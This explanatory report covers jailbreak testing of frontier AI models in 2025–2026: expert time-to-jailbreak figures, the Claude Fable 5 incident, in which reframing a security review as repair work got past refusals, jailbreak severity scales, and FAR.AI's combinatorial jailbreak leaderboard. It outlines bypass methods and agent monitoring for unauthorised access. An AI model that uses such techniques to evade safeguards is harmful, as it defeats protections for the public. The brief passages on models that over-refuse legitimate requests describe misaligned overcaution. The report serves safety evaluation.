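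According to its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI has since added new activation classifiers for sensitive subjects to two versions of the model, Sol and Terra. These can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Other automated systems look for patterns across several conversations. OpenAI also uses a cascade to monitor its own AI agents during training and internal work. It says activation classifiers run at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes. This cascade uses the same two-stage screening, but it looks for misbehaviour by the agents, such as unauthorised access or data theft, and is not a defence against public jailbreaks.

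## 2025–2026: how long expert testers need

Developers ran or paid for most of the classifier tests described so far. The UK's AI Security Institute tests safeguards from outside the companies and measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its red team, led by Xander Davies, has worked with most of the leading developers, including Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The team has found a way past every system it has tried, so the time it needs, rather than its success rate, can separate strong safeguards from weak ones.

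### Ten minutes and seven hours

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for one method that would make the system comply with most requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the earlier system and over seven hours on the later one, a 40-fold difference.

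These times measure different kinds of work. On the earlier system, the expert found and applied a public attack. This is direct evidence about reuse, because anyone else who found it could have tried it too. On the later system, the experts had to develop a new attack. They presumably tried public attacks first and found none that worked well enough, though the Institute does not list what they tried.

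The ratio therefore reflects both that a public jailbreak was no longer enough and that finding a new one took hours. It does not show how much harder it became to invent a jailbreak, because nobody timed the invention of the public one. If that had taken five hours, the time needed to invent a jailbreak would have risen only from five hours to seven.

The change could be larger than 40-fold for someone without expertise. A novice could have copied the public attack, but the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop anything like the new one. Novices who couldn't do so would have to wait for someone else to publish a working jailbreak.

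The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That phrase suggests successive models from one company, but the Institute names neither system and does not say whether one company made both. If different companies made them, some of the difference may reflect how much each spends on safeguards.

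### Differences between subjects and companies

In his December 2025 talk, Davies gave approximate times for two further comparisons. The published summary adds a ratio for open-weight models.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | Over 40 |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
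| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Open-weight and closed models | Not given | Not given | 15 |

If the two systems in the 40-fold comparison had different developers, the tenfold gap between companies could account for much of the difference. In its latest tests at the time, the AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, while other systems took specialists many hours to jailbreak. So at the end of 2025, whether a public jailbreak could be reused depended heavily on which company's model a person used.

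Companies also choose which of their systems get the strongest safeguards. These safeguards had gaps even within a single subject, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models have weaker safeguards still, since users can easily undo the refusal training.

### Why social media and system cards disagree

These differences help explain why a company can report strong defences in a system card while people on social media post harmful answers from the same model. Davies says the company and the posters are often testing different requests. The card may cover a narrow set of biological requests, while the posts may show toxic language or other content that the extra safeguards do not cover. On the model that took his team five hours to jailbreak for biological requests, an expert seeking another kind of harmful answer needed about ten minutes.

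They also have different standards of success. A screenshot shows only that one request worked once, whereas Davies's team looks for universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak can attract a lot of attention online without meeting the team's standard.

A single company's results can vary as much from subject to subject. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests of three models on difficult prompts, without the filters OpenAI uses in its products. Sol, the most capable of the three, gave disallowed responses to about 29 per cent of the prompts about gore but only about 1 per cent of those about non-violent crime. OpenAI built the set around cases its models had handled badly, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. Someone could post one of the gory answers without having found any weakness in the defences against weapons requests.

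### Investment or general capability

The Institute argues that safeguards have improved mainly because companies invested in them. When Davies started this work, some people expected more capable models to understand a situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers. He had not seen evidence that this was the main cause of the improvement.

His data come from a public competition that the Institute ran with Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. The Institute calculated how often selected attacks from the competition succeeded against each model and compared that rate with the model's score on the GPQA science questions. More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but the R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.31, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

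This is evidence against capability having a strong effect, but it does not show that investment made the difference, because the comparison does not measure investment. Davies also called GPQA a flawed benchmark. If the models' scores were close together, the correlation could be weak even if capability mattered a good deal over a wider range. The competition covered many kinds of malicious request, while the 40-fold difference applies only to biology.

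The comparison within a single model is more persuasive. The model's general capability is the same whichever subject a tester chooses, so it cannot explain why biological misuse took testers 30 times as long as other requests. Extra filters and training probably explain the difference. Strict filters on weapons requests also inconvenience fewer people, which may account for part of it.

Results from OpenAI's later models also support the Institute's view. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares several models on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, again without the product's filters. Astra is the most capable GPT-6 model, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest to run.

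| Share of jailbreak prompts refused (per cent) | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 73.8 | 97.3 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 73.0 | 98.2 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 89.3 | 98.3 |
| Cyber | 57.0 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 91.5 |

The improvement looks larger than it was. OpenAI used other models to write prompts that would jailbreak its earlier models, so low scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were to be expected. However, half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the GPT-6 models had not simply learned to recognise that attacker's prompts.

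Luna refused far more of these prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol did, although the two scored almost the same on OpenAI's test of professional health questions (60.8 and 60.5), so better general capability probably doesn't explain the whole gap. OpenAI credits new robustness training for Astra's results, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes further investment in the model's own refusals. OpenAI also warns that some of Luna's high scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

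Capability may still affect how hard a model is to jailbreak. OpenAI says that models which reason before answering are better at following safety policies and resisting attempts to bypass them. But Wei and colleagues' tests with encoded requests showed that greater capability can also help an attacker. If the Institute is broadly right, a more capable model probably won't be much harder to jailbreak unless its developer also spends more on safeguards.

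### How far to trust the hours

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The Institute has tested more than 30 systems but has published times for only a few, without naming the systems or showing how much the times vary between testers. Another expert might have found the right idea sooner or missed it for days.

Luck alone can produce large gaps in how long two systems take to jailbreak. If a tester has the same chance of success in every minute of work and attacks two equally strong systems once each, one will take at least ten times as long as the other about 18 per cent of the time, and at least 40 times as long about 5 per cent of the time. Real testers learn as they go and try promising ideas first, so this is only a rough guide. Still, a tenfold gap between two companies' models would be weak evidence that one is stronger if it came from a single attempt on each.

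Davies said that his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. If the team had better methods by the time it tested the later system, the seven hours understate how much the safeguards had improved, because the team might have needed much longer with only its older methods.

Counting only the time an expert spends on a particular system can also greatly understate the effort behind an attack, because it leaves out earlier work on tools. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, describes the team using a custom program to send thousands of prompts to an AI system until it answered a dangerous request. The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports that an automated search found universal jailbreaks for two leading classifier systems, one from Anthropic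 and one from OpenAI. The Institute spent months developing the search, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the Institute's help. Both companies have since developed mitigations against the attack.

Testers may also have privileges that ordinary attackers lack. For the automated search, OpenAI exempted the Institute's accounts from bans. The Institute says an ordinary user who triggered the filters so often would probably lose the account. Its times are therefore a better guide to the filters' strength than to how long a criminal would need against the full service, where accounts can be banned.

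### Cyber safeguards in 2026

The 2025 comparisons were about biology, but in 2026 the Institute also published or contributed results on computer crime. The Star reported that Davies's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The model was probably GPT-5.5, since the article appeared in May 2026 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card has a section on the Institute's tests of its cyber safeguards. That time is close to the seven hours the team needed for biology in the 2025 comparison, but the subject was different, and "hacking tips" could mean something less demanding than a universal jailbreak.

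The results for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, are more informative. The Institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and the Institute tested it again. OpenAI says the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round up to the launch, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks that the model carried out on its own, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. They also didn't appear to lower the model's scores on public tests of hacking ability, so there was little sign of a jailbreak tax.

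The testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker would have none of this information and would probably need longer. Even so, the safeguards had weaknesses that skilled people could find quickly with this information.

Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the Institute had reported, but the Institute still expected further testing to uncover similar ones. The repeated rounds of testing give some support to that expectation, since testers kept finding new universal jailbreaks after each set of improvements.

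OpenAI's automated tests of the same model gave more favourable results. The company used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 per cent without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10.0 per cent, which fell to zero after OpenAI added mitigations.

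That zero applies to only one attack. The Institute's experts found other universal jailbreaks within hours, so even a very large automated search can miss what skilled people find. The experts had access to the monitor's reasoning and may have used automated tools of their own, so the comparison is not purely between people and computers.

OpenAI also says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. This is compatible with the Institute's results, because a filter can stop many more ordinary attempts and still miss an attack that an expert designed to get past it.

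The filters were also weaker on computer crime than on biology. In difficult tests, OpenAI's monitors detected 94.8 per cent of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6 per cent of the cyber cases, which means they missed nearly four times as large a share of the cyber cases. The two sets may not have been equally difficult, but the difference fits the Institute's earlier finding that companies had made more progress in biology than elsewhere.

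### Tests of GPT-6 Astra

Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework, so a successful jailbreak could do more damage. Before its release in September 2026, four private organisations tested its safeguards. OpenAI reports that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria, which required unlocking behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid while preserving the model's ability to carry out the task. Four private organisations had also tested GPT-5.6, and before launch OpenAI fixed the problems they found.

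This looks like an improvement, but the conditions may have become harder for the testers. OpenAI had let GPT-5.6's testers read the monitor's reasoning. It describes the access for Astra's testers more narrowly, as feedback on which stages of the safeguards blocked a request. OpenAI's own testers could often see Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and they did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added mitigations for these.

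OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations of established attacks on Astra. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The failure of the variations matters more than the failure of the exact copies, because it suggests that Astra's safeguards also stopped some reworded attacks. However, a jailbreak could fail this test and still give an attacker useful partial help, and OpenAI chose both the variations and the standard of success.

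The system card's section on jailbreak testing doesn't describe a round by the AI Security Institute, so it gives no expert time to compare with the hours for GPT-5.6. The Institute published a test of Astra in September, but it examined whether the model would carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. As of 26 October 2026, no post title on the Institute's blog announced a newer measurement of how long its experts need to find a jailbreak.

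## June–November 2026: the Fable 5 jailbreak and severity scales

A developer that learns of a jailbreak usually decides how serious it is and when to fix it. In June 2026, a report of a Claude Fable 5 jailbreak also reached the US government, which restricted the model three days after its release. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor but trained a patch and returned the model to service within three weeks. Developers and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, so the companies involved then began work on a common scale.

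### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable was open to the public, but the less restricted Mythos went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

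After learning of Amazon's report, the government imposed export controls on both models on Friday 12 June. The order, which reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Eastern Time, cited national security and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that repeatedly sent messages to Fable, and the script lost access shortly before 10 p.m.

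Anthropic's other models stayed online. Over the next two weeks, the company reviewed Amazon's evidence with the government and trained a new classifier. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

### Three accounts of one report

In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It also said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had so far described the evidence only verbally.

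Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gave a fuller description after Anthropic showed her the White House's copy of the report and asked for her opinion. In the passages Willison quotes, she says the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but co-operated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

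Moussouris thought Fable had behaved as it should. People who defend software have to find flaws, fix them and check that the fixes work, and she argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing code. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, but the company chose her, so her verdict carries less weight than one from a reviewer both sides had picked.

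Moussouris's description may also explain why the same output looked harmless to some people and alarming to others. Testing a repair often requires attempting the attack it should stop, so the test scripts she describes and the exploit code Anthropic describes could be the same code.

Much less is public about the government's reasoning. Willison quotes an Axios article in which an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the dispute might be mainly about Anthropic's attitude, because officials had felt dismissed. Officials may also have been thinking of Mythos, the underlying model. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* (2026) repeats a claim that the National Security Agency had used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours. Fable is the same model with more safeguards, so even a small gap in them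 could have looked dangerous to anyone who believed that claim. Techzine itself judged the jailbreak trivial and the government's response disproportionate.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and it does not describe what they tested.

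### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main argument for calling the jailbreak minor is that other models could do what Fable had done. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small and much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

If those tests are right, the results in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. The tests are weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, because the researchers worked with known flaws. Their demonstration could not show whether Fable would also find flaws that no other model can. Testing that would require using the same technique on much harder code and comparing Fable's results with Mythos's. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post includes no results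 from such a comparison.

The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic's account. In July Anthropic published the four categories that it uses to decide which cybersecurity requests Fable should answer:

| Category | Examples | What Fable's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
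| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing flaws that someone has already identified | Allow |

Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained fits the low-risk category, because other models could find the same flaws. But Anthropic lists writing exploits as high-risk, with no exception for easy ones. The technique therefore reached a category that Fable should have blocked if the demonstration counts as an exploit, though the demonstration was close to benign if it counts as a test of a repair. Anthropic described the whole episode as routine defensive work, which is reasonable based on what an attacker gained but harder to defend based on the kind of task.

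### What the patch blocked

The new classifier targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's stated block rate of over 99 per cent applies to the specific technique Amazon reported. The company says the rare answers that still get through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

A user could of course try more than once. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

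1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's monitoring could detect a hundred blocked requests in a row. More importantly, the figure does not cover rewordings. In the Rapid Response study, Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier stopped a smaller share of unseen variants than of the original attacks. Anthropic has not given a separate figure for variants of Amazon's technique.

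Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the requests, someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may still get much the same results. The patch therefore helps mainly by stopping attackers from trying the technique on Fable with harder targets, where the stronger model might make a difference.

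The patch also affected people who were not trying to jailbreak anything, because it flags more harmless coding requests. *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a summary by the website AInauten, reports that Fable's overall score on the Apex Sway benchmark was about 10 points lower than in June. The drop would be consistent with Opus 4.8 now answering some of the questions, but this is a single second-hand figure, and the summary does not establish the cause.

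### The safety margin

Fable's safeguards were already strict before the patch. In the month before its release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It also gave the classifiers a much larger "safety margin" than in any earlier launch. With this margin, the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has further to go before it reaches the harmful ones.

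Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 by how dangerous they look, and truly harmful requests score at least 80. If the developer blocks only scores of 80 and above, a rewording that lowers the score by 5 points will let some harmful requests through. If the developer blocks scores of 50 and above, a rewording that lowers the score by 20 points lets through only requests that would normally score between 50 and 70. A harmful request that normally scores 80 would drop to 60 and still be blocked, so an attacker would need to lower its score by more than 30 points.

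Because of the margin, the classifier also blocks honest requests that score between 50 and 80. The margin does not help against a jailbreak that makes the most dangerous requests look innocent. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only requests in the margin or, sometimes, ambiguous requests just beyond it, and it rated every Fable jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by then, although expert testers were still looking.

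The margin also made Fable difficult to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully test the model before the suspension because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 per cent. Testers in that position measure a mixture of two models, and so might anyone who tried a jailbreak on Fable without noticing which model answered.

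Anthropic can change the width of the margin without altering the model. It did so in August, narrowing the margin for biology, as its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains. The June cybersecurity patch had widened the margin to block one technique, so it caught more harmless requests.

### Did pressure produce the patch?

Companies do not usually treat a report like Amazon's as an emergency. Gleave, whose organisation tests models for many leading developers, writes that they listen to reports but dispute the severity of the findings. They also set their own timetables for updating safeguards and do not guarantee they will act. Anthropic also disputed the severity of Amazon's finding, but this time it could not offer its newest models to anyone until the government was satisfied.

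Government pressure is the most plausible reason Anthropic patched the jailbreak so quickly. The company believed that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and it said the fix would inconvenience legitimate users. A developer free to choose might well have left the gap open or waited until it had a more precise filter.

A single case cannot show how much difference the pressure made. The Rapid Response work suggests that Anthropic can retrain a classifier quickly, and it might have blocked a technique that Amazon had documented even if no official had seen the report. No published record shows how long the company normally takes to block a minor jailbreak, so nobody can say whether 18 days from the order to the new classifier was much faster than usual.

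It is also unclear whether the patch ended the controls. On the day the government lifted them, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell them promptly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. If the Axios source was right that officials had felt dismissed, these promises may have mattered as much as the classifier.

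Government pressure can also misdirect effort, because officials react to the jailbreaks they hear about, which may not be the most dangerous. A company could immediately patch a jailbreak that lets its model do what several weaker models can do because the White House heard about it, while a more harmful one that a small group keeps private goes unpatched. The threat of controls may affect other companies too. Techzine described OpenAI as seemingly "spooked" by the episode when it chose to release GPT-5.6 in stages, but cited no statement from OpenAI giving that reason.

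### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies rate flaws in their products on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which helps them decide which flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that jailbreaks need a similar scale, because no developer will ever eliminate them and organisations have to set priorities.

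In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only cybersecurity. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

The level depends on how the jailbreak scores on Anthropic's four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

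Capability gain concerns hacking skill, whereas ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak might give even an expert hacker valuable new abilities but need a prompting specialist to operate it. Poor output lowers the capability gain, because if only two of a jailbroken model's ten supposed exploits work, an attacker needs enough expertise to recognise those two. The scale can therefore account for a jailbreak tax.

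Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level if they think it underestimates the risk, but they cannot lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also do so if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if an attacker could combine it with another one that has not been fixed.

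Such a floor should make it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing report. The protection is incomplete, because a technique with a capability gain of 0 is scored CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Based on Anthropic's tests of weaker models, the Amazon jailbreak would get that score. An assessor who thought Anthropic had not explored the technique's limits could score it higher, and the floor would then apply. The scale therefore cannot settle a disagreement about capability gain, which was the main point in dispute in June.

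Anthropic said it would start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers were using to cripple power grids or banks. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. Neither of its two posts sets a deadline for patching less severe jailbreaks.

### The same flaw in 2021 and today

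Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could, they would have gained access to a great many systems that nobody yet knew how to protect. The jailbreak would score high on capability gain, and the other three scores would add to that.

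If someone uses a jailbreak to get the same answer from a present-day model, the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. Log4Shell is famous and every security scanner detects it, so the attacker could have found it without the model. The rule against lowering a level applies only within a single assessment, so it allows this lower rating, which comes from a new assessment with a different baseline.

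This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains, but it means that when one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model that can do the same things become less severe on the scale. The other companies then have less reason to patch them, although the world is no safer. An open-weight release would have a more lasting effect, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

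The baseline also depends on which tools an assessor knows about and how hard the assessor tries to get results from them. Anthropic tested at least eight other models on the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. An assessor who tried only one weak model might have concluded that Fable was doing something new.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. As Kumari explains, the framework also rates jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards on four factors: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), the Forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December and advises people not to rely on it in the meantime.

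Each factor gets a score from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope together measure severity, while the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. The framework then combines these into a final rating from low to critical. The main differences from Anthropic's draft are in how the scores are defined:

| | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
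| Lowest breadth or scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on one action or target, and nobody can adapt it |
| Lowest ease of discovery | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure |

The Forum's highest score for capability gain uses the unguarded model as its standard. An assessor can check this by running the same tasks with and without safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 on CyberGym. A perfect jailbreak of a model that is no better than freely available tools would meet that standard but give an attacker nothing new. The framework gives a 0 to jailbreaks that offer no improvement on existing tools, so that rule presumably takes priority.

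Tom's Hardware does not mention secrecy among the Forum's grounds for a low score, so ease of discovery may have become a clearer measure. If the Forum has dropped secrecy, the score will reflect more how strong the safeguards are and less whether people have kept a jailbreak secret. Cost now counts explicitly, and FAR.AI had already made it the basis of the leaderboard announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

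The Forum also gives capability gain more influence over the final rating. A public jailbreak that anyone can use for many tasks but that barely improves on existing tools might score 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three measures. Another might be hard to find and use and work for only a narrow range of tasks, but let the model perform those as well as it would without safeguards. It might score 3 for capability gain and 1, 1 and 0 on the others. Adding the scores gives the first jailbreak 10 points and the second 5, although the second might be far more dangerous in the hands of a capable group. In Anthropic's draft, an assessor could raise the second rating but could not lower the first. Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling in the Forum's framework, which could correct both ratings, though the article describes the effect only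 for a score of 0.

The Forum says that a jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful. For example, someone might jailbreak a model to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell such attacks, so the jailbreak would score 0 for capability gain unless it made the attack more effective than those on sale. The developer should still deal with it through its ordinary policies.

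Tom's Hardware considers the Forum's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. Both scales measure how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak rated serious in 2026 could rate 0 in 2028 even if nobody patched it. Fewer severe jailbreaks on either scale could therefore mean that safeguards had improved, or only that freely available tools had caught up.

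## July–October 2026: known techniques tried on many models

If one model refuses a request, a user can take it to another, so one company's strong safeguards may achieve little if a rival's model of similar ability is easy to jailbreak. Safeguards had been hard to compare across companies because most companies tested their own models with their own questions. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same jailbreaks against leading models from four companies and published the results as the AI Security Leaderboard. In October Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation, reported a simpler test of 134 models.

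### Fifteen hundred combinations

Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks. Twenty-three carry the harmful request and can work alone. The other 44 support it, for example by changing the format of the text, claiming false authority or sending a fixed follow-up message. Most of the blocks came from public sources, and FAR.AI devised a few.

The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested a sample of 1,500. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500 using blocks that tend to work in practice.

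The test set held 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half were technical requests that were harmful whatever the user's intentions, and half stated a harmful aim openly. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. They dropped those that worked on fewer than half, repeated the step with 24 new requests, and ran the remaining combinations on all 72. The first round probably lost few good jailbreaks, since one that works on 75 per cent of requests has about a 97 per cent chance of passing it.

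| Universal jailbreaks found | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Among 500 expert-designed combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |

A combination counted if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one domain. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all 1,500.

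Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. The expert did best in the domains where random search also did well, which suggests that the expert mainly found more ways to exploit the same weaknesses. One person designed all 500 combinations, so another expert might have got quite different totals.

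Automated graders passed an answer only if it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half the harmful details on a checklist. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, the graders wrongly passed 2.3 per cent of the failures and missed 23.6 per cent of the successes. The counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Nobody checked whether the answers were accurate, so a jailbreak tax could have made some of them useless. Timm and colleagues doubt this matters much, citing *Jailbroken frontier models retain their capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the tax disappears in more capable models.

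### Biology first, again

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two weak ones, partly because of the companies' filters. The researchers also sent the technical requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many the filters blocked before the model wrote anything.

| Plain technical requests blocked (per cent) | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
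|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 38.9 | 2.8 | 100 | 2.8 |
| Biological | 80.6 | 97.2 | 100 | 80.6 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.8 | 0 | 100 | 19.9 |
| Explosives | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5.6 |
| Cyber | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80.6 |

Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, had evidently prioritized biology, while their filters stopped none of the cyber requests at this stage. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters stopped few chemistry requests, yet no chemistry jailbreak reached the bar on that model, so most of the protection must have come from the model's own refusals or from filters that act later.

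The graders may have contributed to the biology result, because they missed a third of the real successes in biology, more than in any other domain. The share they missed must have varied between jailbreaks, since ten biology jailbreaks cleared the bar on the older Grok 4.3. If the graders had missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, even a perfect biology jailbreak would have scored only 67 per cent, too low to clear the bar.

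### How 63 finds became $58

FAR.AI calculated its headline average costs by dividing what it had spent on the random search for each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The averages were $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which imply total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates its result when it claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. The $58 average counts any jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and random search found none that worked in biology.

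The average also has two weaknesses as a measure of an attacker's costs. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten variations on one idea count as ten finds. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost for an attacker who tests combinations in random order and stops at the first one that proves reliable:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy factor.

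The attacker first tries each combination eight times and drops it if it works fewer than four times. Confirming that a survivor is universal takes 103 attempts in all, enough to tell a true success rate of 85 per cent from one of 75 per cent with reasonable confidence. If a tenth of the combinations survive the first check, the average number of attempts per combination is

8 + 0.10 × (103 − 8) = 17.5.

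How many combinations an attacker has to try depends on how common the working ones are. If 50 in 1,000 would pass both checks, the attacker will find one after about 20 tries on average.

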